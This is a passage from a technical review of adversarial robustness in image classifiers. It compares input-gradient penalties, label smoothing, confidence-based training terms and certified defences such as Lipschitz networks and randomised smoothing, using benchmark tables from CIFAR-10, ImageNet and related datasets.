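| Input-gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% |
| Input-gradient penalty | GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% |
| Input-gradient penalty | SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% |
| Adversarial training | ReLU | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| Adversarial training | GELU | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| Adversarial training | SiLU | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Switching from ReLU to GELU raised robust accuracy by 23 points with the penalty and by one point with adversarial training. With smooth activations, the penalty was within three points of adversarial training.

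The explanation is that the derivatives used to reduce the penalty miss some of the ways the input gradient changes with the network's parameters. A ReLU's slope is 0 when the unit is off and 1 when it is on, so the input gradient jumps whenever a unit switches, and the derivatives leave out these jumps. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) notes, as Varga and colleagues did earlier, that a penalty on the gradient of a ReLU network's output therefore gives the biases no training signal, although they help determine where units switch.

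With cross-entropy, the loss gradient weights the logit gradients by terms that depend on the predicted probabilities, which the biases affect. In a ReLU network, changing the biases can therefore reduce the input-gradient penalty only by changing the probabilities, not by making the logits less steep. With a smooth activation, it can also make the logits less steep. This follows from the formula for the gradient, but no experiment has measured how much it matters.

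Input-gradient penalties do not strictly require smooth activations. Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 networks used ReLUs and gained substantial robustness, perhaps helped by a finite step that can cross the points where units switch on or off. Varga and colleagues saw no training problems that they could attribute to the jumps in the gradient at these points. They suggest that a single update rarely switches many units.

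Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried only one penalty strength on the ReLU network, and its accuracy on unaltered images collapsed. A weaker penalty would probably have preserved more accuracy on both unaltered and attacked images. The experiment therefore shows that smooth activations let a network tolerate a penalty strong enough to rival adversarial training. Training smooth networks also crashed without an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each parameter, or if the initial learning rate was too high. Either problem might explain some earlier disappointing results.

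*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* avoids the problem for ReLU networks by not differentiating with respect to the input. It computes a few sensitive input directions from the weights and the values inside the network, then penalises the network's response along them. On MNIST, it required about as much computation per epoch as 2.8 PGD steps. It matched three-step adversarial training for perturbations up to 2% of the image's l2 length, and 40-step training up to 1.2%. It did worse than each beyond those sizes, as expected, because it describes the network only near each image.

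### What confidence contributes

The ImageNet recipe already limits confidence. It uses label smoothing of 0.1, along with mixup, which blends pairs of training images, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image onto another. Mixup and CutMix also combine the labels in the same proportions as the images. A blend of 60% cat and 40% dog therefore has targets of about 0.54 and 0.36 after smoothing, and no class has a target much above 0.9.

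These soft targets probably stop the network from reducing the penalty just by enlarging its logits, since both the loss and the penalty rise again once p exceeds its target. Mixup may also help by requiring the probabilities to change gradually from one image to another.

This is an inference, because Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues didn't train a network without the soft targets. The adversarially trained networks used the same recipe, so the comparison between the two methods is fair, but it's unclear whether the penalty would do as well with ordinary labels. Soft targets weren't enough on their own, since the ReLU network that failed was also trained with them.

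In another experiment, they rewarded the network when the gradient of a logit had its largest values along the edges in the image, and didn't penalize the gradient's size. The network can't increase this reward by changing its confidence, because the reward measures only the gradient's direction, which stays the same when all the logits are multiplied by a constant. The resulting Swin Transformer had 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, more than 60% of the figure for adversarial training.

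They also found that a small loss gradient does not guarantee robustness in ordinary networks. Ten-step PGD failed against an ordinary ResNet-50 on about 25 of 10,000 ImageNet images (0.25%), but AutoAttack succeeded on all of those. The l1 norm of the loss gradient averaged 0.030 on those images and 3,021 on the rest. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the norm averaged 11.78 on the images where PGD failed, almost 400 times the ordinary network's average, yet the model kept 34.96% accuracy under AutoAttack.

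The gradients are probably tiny because the model's confidence is saturated, though the paper doesn't report the probabilities. If the logit gradients on those images were of typical size, 1 − p would have to be around 10⁻⁵. PGD can still use the signs of a gradient that small, but 0.030 is an average, and the gradient may have rounded to zero on some of the images. This explanation fits an ordinary Swin Transformer less well. PGD failed on 2.77% of images for that model, and the gradients on those images still averaged 546, only about seven times smaller than on the others.

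### Adding a confidence penalty

Varga and colleagues trained small networks on 2,000 MNIST images, combining the entropy penalty with either the input-gradient penalty or their randomly estimated Jacobian penalty. They measured only accuracy on unaltered images.

| MNIST, 2,000 training images | No gradient penalty | Jacobian penalty | Input-gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No entropy penalty | 97.39% | 97.79% | 97.89% |
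| Entropy penalty | 97.57% | 97.89% | 98.07% |

The entropy penalty added 0.18 points both alone and on top of the input-gradient penalty, so the two gains were additive. The best weight for the input-gradient penalty fell from 50 to 10 when the entropy penalty was present, as expected from the (1 − p)² factor. If the entropy penalty lowers confidence enough to make 1 − p about 2.2 times as large, the input-gradient penalty becomes five times as strong at the same weight and ν.

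On 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, all three penalties improved on the baseline accuracy of 55.63%. The input-gradient penalty reached 57.45%, the entropy penalty alone 58.30%, and the Jacobian penalty 59.24%. The gaps between the penalties are modest given that the standard deviation between runs was 1.5 to 1.8 points. These results don't show whether combining input-gradient and output penalties makes a network more robust.

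In *Neural Uncertainty Principle*, Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested a combination of input-gradient and output methods under attack. Their method uses the input gradient without penalising its size. During fine-tuning, they select images that the network misclassifies or is very unsure about. They score each pixel by multiplying its value by the matching entry in the loss gradient, then largely replace the highest-scoring pixels with random values. The network trains on the altered images. A second version adds a penalty on the variance of the logits, which is much like logit squeezing.

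The table shows their CIFAR-10 results at an l∞ limit of 8/255, with TRADES as their reference. The last two columns show results against Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and with the scale-invariant DLR loss.

| Network and training | Unaltered images | PGD, 20 steps | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, masking | 85.27% | 77.55% | 77.02% | 1.28% |
| ResNet-18, masking and logit penalty | 87.64% | 62.71% | 36.92% | 43.29% |
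| ResNet-18, TRADES | 74.57% | 44.14% | 43.92% | 42.27% |
| EfficientNet-B0, masking | 83.91% | 69.10% | 68.28% | 0.20% |
| EfficientNet-B0, masking and logit penalty | 81.18% | 48.48% | 21.89% | 28.36% |
| EfficientNet-B0, TRADES | 56.88% | 30.65% | 30.48% | 28.05% |
| ViT-Tiny, masking | 71.49% | 39.19% | 29.49% | 13.96% |
| ViT-Tiny, masking and logit penalty | 71.24% | 43.15% | 14.59% | 15.91% |
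| ViT-Tiny, TRADES | 71.95% | 32.95% | 32.46% | 35.51% |

Masking alone mostly defeated attacks that use cross-entropy. ResNet-18 appeared to have 77% robust accuracy, but only 1.28% remained when the attack used the DLR loss instead. Adding the logit penalty raised accuracy under the DLR attack to 43.29%, slightly above TRADES, but lowered accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy by 40 points.

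An attacker can choose either loss, so a network's robust accuracy can't exceed the lower of the two Auto-PGD figures. The logit penalty raised this upper limit from 1.28% to 36.92% for ResNet-18 and from 0.20% to 21.89% for EfficientNet-B0, but barely raised it for ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer. All three networks scored lower than with TRADES, though training ResNet-18 with the logit penalty took less than a third as long.

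Even the lower figures may be too high. The ResNet-18 trained with the combined method had 62.71% accuracy under ordinary PGD but 36.92% under Auto-PGD, although both attacks used cross-entropy. The two figures differ by only 0.22 points for TRADES. The 26-point gap suggests that attacks easily get stuck on the combined model's loss surface, as happened with logit squeezing and label smoothing. Zhang, Lou and colleagues present the method as a test of their theory, not as a finished defence, and didn't run the full AutoAttack.

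The logit penalty may not have caused all of the change. The second version also includes a term that pulls the network's output on a masked image towards its output on a blank image of the same average brightness. A blank image contains no information about the class, so this term probably lowers confidence too.

### Other comparisons, and attacks that transfer

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, penalise the gradient of log Σ exp(zⱼ), which doesn't fade to zero as confidence rises. This gradient equals Σ pⱼ∇zⱼ, the average of the logit gradients weighted by probability, so it approaches the gradient of the correct logit as p approaches 1. If the logits always sum to zero, the penalty is the same as Ross and Doshi-Velez's certainty sensitivity, which replaces the label with equal probabilities for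 all classes.

Yang and colleagues tested their penalty on BlockMNIST, which attaches an irrelevant pattern to each MNIST digit. Under 20 steps of l∞ PGD, their penalty gave 29.36% accuracy, compared with 21.14% for an input-gradient penalty and 28.05% for PGD training. It also reduced accuracy on unaltered images to 93.05%, while PGD training kept 98.97%. They define the input-gradient penalty on the correct class's logit, not on the cross-entropy loss. Under that definition, neither penalty has the (1 − p) factor, so the result can't show whether removing the factor helps. Twenty steps of PGD are also too weak a test to rule out gradient masking.

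Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, compared label smoothing with gradient penalties to learn which networks produce adversarial examples that also fool other networks. Their theory points to smoothness and gradient similarity. They measure smoothness by the average curvature of the loss in its most curved direction, and gradient similarity by the cosine of the angle between the loss gradients of the network that produces the examples and the network being attacked.

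Label smoothing made the loss smoother on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, but it reduced gradient similarity, and the resulting adversarial examples transferred less well. The input-gradient and Jacobian penalties improved smoothness faster and more reliably than methods that regularise gradients with respect to the network's weights. They worked best for transfer when Zhang, Hu and colleagues combined them with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights where small changes don't raise the loss much. This method added the gradient similarity that the penalties lacked.

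The smoothness measurements are hard to interpret because the curvature of the loss depends on confidence. In the two-class case, shrinking the logits lowers the curvature for images with p below about 0.92 and can raise it for more confident ones. Label smoothing could therefore improve the average without making the logits less steep relative to the gaps between them. The transfer results are more directly useful for testing defences, because adversarial examples made on a label-smoothed network are likely to be a weaker test than those made on an ordinary one.

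## Confidence in adversarially trained and certified classifiers

Adversarial training and certified defences both limit how much a classifier's output can change near an image, so neither needs a confidence penalty to be robust, which makes it easier to see what confidence adds. In adversarial training, modest label smoothing slightly raises accuracy under AutoAttack, but so does a term that rewards higher confidence. Certified defences prove that no perturbation shorter than some radius can change the prediction, and training that narrows the logit gap can directly shrink that radius.

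### Why a perturbed image may need a softer label

Adversarial training normally gives each perturbed image the label of the original. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argue that this introduces label errors. A perturbation meant to make a cat look less like a cat might leave an image that deserves the label "cat" with a probability of only 0.9. In a large set of such images, all labelled "cat", about 10% of the labels would be wrong. If the other nine classes share the remaining probability equally, the correct target is the one that label smoothing gives at α ≈ 0.11.

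They also prove a lower bound on the share of wrong labels. Apart from a sampling term that shrinks as the training set grows, the bound is

(ε/2)(1 − q)(c/L) − (ε²/4)C

Here q is the average true probability of the assigned label on unaltered images, L limits how fast that probability changes with the input, and c and C are its smallest and largest curvatures near an image. For small ε, the bound grows with the perturbation limit and with the ambiguity of the original images. But the proof holds only if the true probability curves upwards in every direction, which is impossible at an image where it peaks. The usual limit of 8/255 is also meant to be too small to change what a person sees. The theorem therefore explains how wrong labels could arise but doesn't estimate how many there are in CIFAR-10.

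Dong and colleagues use the idea to explain robust overfitting. In long adversarial training runs, accuracy on attacked test images peaks and then falls, while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. To test the explanation, they perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using an adversarially trained network, and then ran ordinary training on the fixed set. Overfitting appeared at large perturbation limits such as 16/255, but not with unaltered images or with Gaussian noise at a radius of 80/255.

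Dong and colleagues then trained a second network on labels that mixed the ordinary label with the probabilities a first adversarially trained network gave each attacked image. They chose the mixture and a temperature by minimising cross-entropy on attacked validation images. For CIFAR-10, the first network's probabilities received a weight of 0.8 and a temperature of 1.47, so the best labels were softer than that network's own predictions. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 rose from 47.35% to 49.05% at the best point in training and from 41.42% to 48.80% at the end, so most of the benefit came from preventing the decline late in training.

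### How much label smoothing helps

Ordinary label smoothing gives a smaller gain. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) varied the smoothing strength when training CIFAR-10 networks on ten-step PGD examples.

| Smoothing | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | Wide network, AutoAttack | Wide network, 10-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.51% | 52.19% | 56.60% |
| 0.1 | 48.76% | 52.74% | 56.88% |
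| 0.2 | 49.20% | 53.00% | 57.31% |
| 0.3 | 49.24% | 52.70% | 57.55% |
| 0.4 | 48.83% | 52.71% | 57.63% |

The best settings raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.7 or 0.8 points and hardly changed accuracy on unaltered images. For the wide network, accuracy under PGD kept rising up to a smoothing strength of 0.4, while accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at 0.2. Some of the PGD gain from stronger smoothing therefore probably did not reflect real robustness, even though these networks were trained on strong attacks.

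Other training choices matter more than label smoothing. Raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 improved the wide network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.43% to 52.19%. In a network twice as wide, with a smooth activation function, label smoothing of 0.1 made almost no difference (53.64% against 53.66%) and 0.2 slightly reduced accuracy. Pang and colleagues recommend a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 and attribute the benefit to better-calibrated confidence, since adversarially trained networks classify only 80% to 85% of unaltered images correctly. The ImageNet recipe that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used in 2024 also included label smoothing of 0.1.

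Giving every wrong class the same probability discards information about which classes an image resembles. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Soften to Defend*, keep that information by mixing the ordinary label with a running average of the network's own predictions on the unaltered and attacked images. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Labels | Best point in training | End of training |
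|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.7% | 40.2% |
| Uniform smoothing, 0.2 | 48.4% | 44.6% |
| Mixed with the network's predictions | 51.2% | 50.2% |

Both kinds of soft label discourage extreme confidence, so lower confidence alone can't explain why one works so much better. The running average may also help by making the targets more stable, and the comparison doesn't separate this effect from that of the information about similar classes.

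Too much softening hurts here as well. When Yu and colleagues increased the weight on the predictions from 0.2 to 0.8, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 83.5% to 69.1%, and robust accuracy fell from 54.9% to 48.3%. The robust figures were probably measured with PGD, because 54.9% is higher than the method's best result under AutoAttack.

### Smoothing with single-step adversarial training

Label smoothing is riskier when training uses a single attack step. To show why, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (*Guidance Through Surrogate*, 2022) built a deliberately misleading defence called Mask-AT. Mask-AT adds random noise of up to several times ε to each image, takes one FGSM step, and clips the result to within ε of the original. The network then trains on the perturbed image with a heavily smoothed label.

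With noise of up to 6ε and no smoothing, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 had 0% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Lowering the target for the correct class to 0.25 raised accuracy to about 75%. To check whether the gain was real, Naseer and colleagues used an attack guided by a second network without gradient masking. They also tested feature scattering and AvMix, two published defences that use strong smoothing. Every network in the table trained with smoothed labels, and the perturbation limit was 8/255.

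| Training | CIFAR-10, 100-step PGD | CIFAR-10, guided attack | CIFAR-100, 100-step PGD | CIFAR-100, guided attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask-AT | 72.9% | 29.7% | 39.5% | 1.6% |
| Feature scattering | 68.6% | 40.9% | 42.0% | 1.1% |
| AvMix | 70.4% | 46.4% | 43.2% | 1.9% |
| Multi-step PGD training | 46.8% | 44.7% | 25.6% | 23.4% |
| TRADES | 53.1% | 51.9% | 28.3% | 25.4% |

Under PGD, the first three methods appeared far more robust than multi-step training, but they had almost no robustness on CIFAR-100. An attacker could discover this without a second network. Against feature scattering on CIFAR-100, Auto-PGD left 44.8% accuracy with the cross-entropy loss but only 3.0% with the scale-invariant DLR loss.

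Naseer and colleagues argue that smoothing weakens the loss's gradient with respect to every logit, which flattens the loss near the training images. The algebra doesn't support this for confident predictions. If the predicted probability of the correct class is 0.99 and its smoothed target is 0.5, smoothing increases the size of the correct logit's gradient from 0.01 to 0.49. Their experiment is more convincing, and it also shows that the masking largely disappears when training uses ten attack steps.

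They add that heavy smoothing can reduce real robustness in multi-step training, citing a fall from 52.8% to 51.9% for TRADES on CIFAR-10. But in all five similar comparisons in their tables, which span PGD training, TRADES and three datasets, the smoothed network did better by 0.3 to 0.9 points. Their results therefore don't establish that a target of 0.5 is harmful.

### Robust models are usually less overconfident

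Adversarial training lowers confidence even with ordinary labels. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) compared 71 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary models of the same architectures. They measured overconfidence as the average probability a model gives to its wrong predictions. The robust models were consistently less overconfident, even on unaltered images. After a PGD attack, the ordinary CIFAR-10 models were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right.

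Lower overconfidence doesn't always mean better calibration. Grabinski and colleagues found that some robust models were no better calibrated on unaltered images. They report average calibration errors of 0.67 for ordinary CIFAR-10 models and 0.19 for robust ones, but the first figure looks too high, because under the usual measure a highly confident model that is right 95% of the time can't have an error much above 0.1.

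Low confidence also does not mean that a model is robust. Two architectures in the study had unusually low confidence whether or not they were adversarially trained. One normalises its features and final-layer weights, which limits the size of the logits, and the other combines three networks. Some adversarially trained models are instead extremely confident, such as the text classifiers that Raina and colleagues studied.

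### Weighting examples by confidence and rewarding confidence

Confidence can also determine how much each example contributes to training. MART, a form of adversarial training that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, penalises differences between the network's predictions on an unaltered image and its attacked version. It multiplies this penalty by 1 − p, where p is the confidence on the unaltered image. For the same difference in predictions, an image at p = 0.6 therefore counts 40 times as much as one at p = 0.99.

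The evidence for this weighting is mixed. Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, tested MART on a wide CIFAR-10 network. MART was more accurate than standard adversarial training under 20-step PGD (58.10% against 56.32%) but slightly less accurate under AutoAttack (51.11% against 51.92%). On Tiny ImageNet, MART was ahead under AutoAttack, at 19.18% against 17.91%. MAIL, which weights examples by gaps between predicted probabilities, reached 60.49% under PGD on CIFAR-10 but only 47.11% under AutoAttack.

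Fakorede and colleagues' own method rewards confidence during adversarial training. For an attacked image, it computes

M = √( Σⱼ (pⱼ − p)² / (K − 1) )

where p is the probability of the correct class, pⱼ is the probability of class j, and K is the number of classes. This resembles a standard deviation, but it measures spread around the correct class's probability instead of around the mean. For the cat picture, with probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, M is 0.77. It would be 0 if all the classes were equally likely and 1 if the network were certain of "cat".

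Training subtracts βM from the loss, with β = 3 in most experiments, but only when the correct class has the highest probability. If a wrong class had the highest probability, increasing M could make the error worse.

With two classes, M is 2p − 1. Cross-entropy widens the logit gap with a gradient of magnitude 1 − p. When the network classifies an attacked image correctly, the new term adds 6p(1 − p), which makes the total four to seven times as large, depending on p. Attacked images that the network misclassifies receive only the cross-entropy gradient. The method therefore gives relatively more weight to attacked images that the network classifies correctly, whereas MART gives more weight to images on which the network is unsure.

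It nevertheless improved accuracy under AutoAttack in every setting that Fakorede and colleagues report.

| Dataset and network | Standard adversarial training | With the new term | TRADES | TRADES with the new term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 47.95% | 49.56% | 48.96% | 50.80% |
| CIFAR-10, wide network | 51.92% | 53.57% | 53.07% | 54.21% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 24.07% | 26.38% | 24.65% | 26.45% |
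| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 45.95% | 47.15% | 46.45% | 49.21% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 17.91% | 20.01% | 16.82% | 19.71% |

The improvement doesn't seem to come from gradient masking, which usually raises accuracy more under PGD than under AutoAttack. Adding the term to standard adversarial training of the wide network raised accuracy by only 0.46 points under 20-step PGD but by 1.65 points under AutoAttack.

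Both raising and lowering confidence can thus help adversarial training. Either change can affect how well the network learns to keep the correct class's logit largest on new images, although robust accuracy doesn't measure how much larger that logit is.

### Certificates from a Lipschitz constant

Some certified defences do use the size of the logit gap directly. They build the network so that a perturbation of l2 length d can't move the list of logits by more than Ld, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant. The most damaging movement lowers the correct logit and raises a rival's by the same amount, which narrows their gap by √2 Ld. The prediction is therefore safe within a radius of

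logit gap / (√2 L)

where the gap is to the strongest rival. For the cat picture, that gap is 2, so a network with L = 1 has a certified radius of 2/1.414, or 1.41. If training had left a gap of only 1 under the same limit on L, the radius would be 0.71.

Dividing the finished network's logits by 2 halves both the gap and L, so the correct certificate remains 1.41. Lower confidence reduces the certificate only when the gap shrinks and L doesn't.

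Label smoothing can therefore limit the certified radius. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the optimal logit gap is 4.51, which gives a radius of 3.19 at L = 1, far larger than the radii in standard tests. At α = 0.95, which Shafahi and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, the optimal gap is 0.42 and the radius is 0.30. An image with that gap could not be certified at 108/255 (0.42), a common test radius.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, keep L small by controlling each layer, since L can't exceed the product of the layers' constants. Many of their layers multiply the features by a matrix of the form

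I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

This matrix reverses some directions and leaves the others unchanged, so it preserves length and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The network can then certify an image with a single forward pass.

The guarantee is conservative because L is an upper limit on sensitivity. A medium-sized BRONet classified 40.4% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly with a certified radius of at least 108/255, which is its certified accuracy at that radius. Its accuracy under AutoAttack at the same limit was 62.6%. The true robust accuracy lies between the two figures.

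### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing, which is unrelated to label smoothing, gets its certificate from a probability. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to an image many times, classifies every noisy copy, and returns the most common class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no perturbation shorter than

σ Φ⁻¹(p_A)

can change the result. Here p_A is a lower bound on the top class's probability under noise, and must exceed 0.5. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. At σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32 when p_A is 0.9.

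| p_A | Certified radius at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 0.58 |
| 0.999 | 0.77 |

The formula resembles the Lipschitz certificate because a perturbation of length d can lower Φ⁻¹ of the true probability by at most d/σ. The prediction cannot change while that value is above zero, which means the probability is above 0.5.

Lowering p_A always shrinks the radius, but p_A is a share of votes, not a softmax probability. If the underlying network gives "cat" a softmax probability of 0.51 on every noisy copy, "cat" wins every vote. Dividing that network's logits by a temperature changes its confidence but none of its votes, so the certificate stays the same. A confidence penalty during training reduces the certificate only if it makes the predictions less consistent under noise.

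The number of samples also limits the radius. If all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the true probability of that label is at least 0.99993 at a 99.9% confidence level, which gives a radius of about 0.95 at σ = 0.25. Because it relies on sampling, the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong and requires far more computation per image than the Lipschitz method.

### Why limiting large margins can raise certified accuracy

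Certified accuracy does not increase when an image's certified radius grows beyond the one tested. Suppose two images have certified radii of 0.8 and 0.1, and the test radius is 36/255, or about 0.14. Only the first counts. If a different loss gives them radii of 0.5 and 0.2, both count, even though the average radius has fallen from 0.45 to 0.35.

Lai and colleagues argue that a network with a small L has to make such trade-offs because a small L limits Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can fit random labels. This limit makes it hard to give every training example a large margin. In their tests, no training example had a margin above 2.0, even when they increased the reward for large margins.

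That reward came from an earlier method, certificate regularisation, which subtracts γ times the logit gap from cross-entropy whenever the gap is positive. Their alternative, the logit annealing loss, is

−T(1 − p)^β log p

To calculate p, the method subtracts an offset ξ from the correct logit, divides all the logits by T, and applies softmax. The usual settings are T = 0.75, ξ = 2 and β = 5. The offset makes the network appear less confident than it is, so training keeps widening small gaps between the correct logit and the others. The factor (1 − p)^β sharply reduces the loss on examples whose gaps are already large.

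The table shows how strongly each loss widens the gap in a two-class network, calculated from the formulas with γ = 0.5.

| Logit gap | Cross-entropy | With certificate regularisation | Logit annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.07 |

The gradient of logit annealing with respect to the gap is 16 times as large at a gap of 0.5 as at a gap of 2. The ratio is about 3 for cross-entropy alone and 1.4 when certificate regularisation is added. Lai and colleagues say that the gradient of certificate regularisation grows without limit as p approaches 1. This is true of the gradient with respect to p, but the gradient with respect to the gap is constant.

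Replacing cross-entropy with logit annealing raised certified accuracy in a small Lipschitz network on all three datasets they tested.

| Dataset and loss | Unaltered images | Radius 36/255 | Radius 72/255 | Radius 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 77.5% | 62.1% | 44.8% | 29.2% |
| CIFAR-10, logit annealing | 76.9% | 63.4% | 47.2% | 32.6% |
| CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | 48.5% | 34.1% | 22.6% | 14.4% |
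| CIFAR-100, logit annealing | 48.6% | 35.4% | 24.5% | 16.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet, cross-entropy | 38.0% | 26.3% | 17.0% | 10.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, logit annealing | 39.4% | 28.1% | 18.2% | 11.6% |

These gains can't come from gradient masking, because the certificates don't depend on an attack. The distribution of radii also changed as intended. The median was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with certificate regularisation and 0.284 with logit annealing. Certificate regularisation spread the radii more widely than logit annealing, with a variance of 0.100 compared with 0.080.

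The comparison with cross-entropy doesn't isolate the effect of limiting large margins, since the new loss also adds an offset and a temperature. A CIFAR-100 test varied only β, the strength of the limit. Increasing β from 1 to 7 raised certified accuracy at radius 36/255 from 35.48% to 35.72%, but lowered it at 108/255 from 17.19% to 16.05%. Much of the gain over cross-entropy therefore probably comes from the offset, and the limit probably shifts some of the training's emphasis from large radii to small ones.

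The same trade-off appears in the medium-sized BRONet on CIFAR-10. The logit annealing loss raised its certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 from 68.9% to 69.7%, but reduced it at 108/255 from 42.7% to 40.7%. But on ImageNet, adding the loss to an existing Lipschitz network, LiResNet, improved certified accuracy at all three radii, from 35.3% to 36.6% at the smallest and from 16.9% to 18.7% at the largest.
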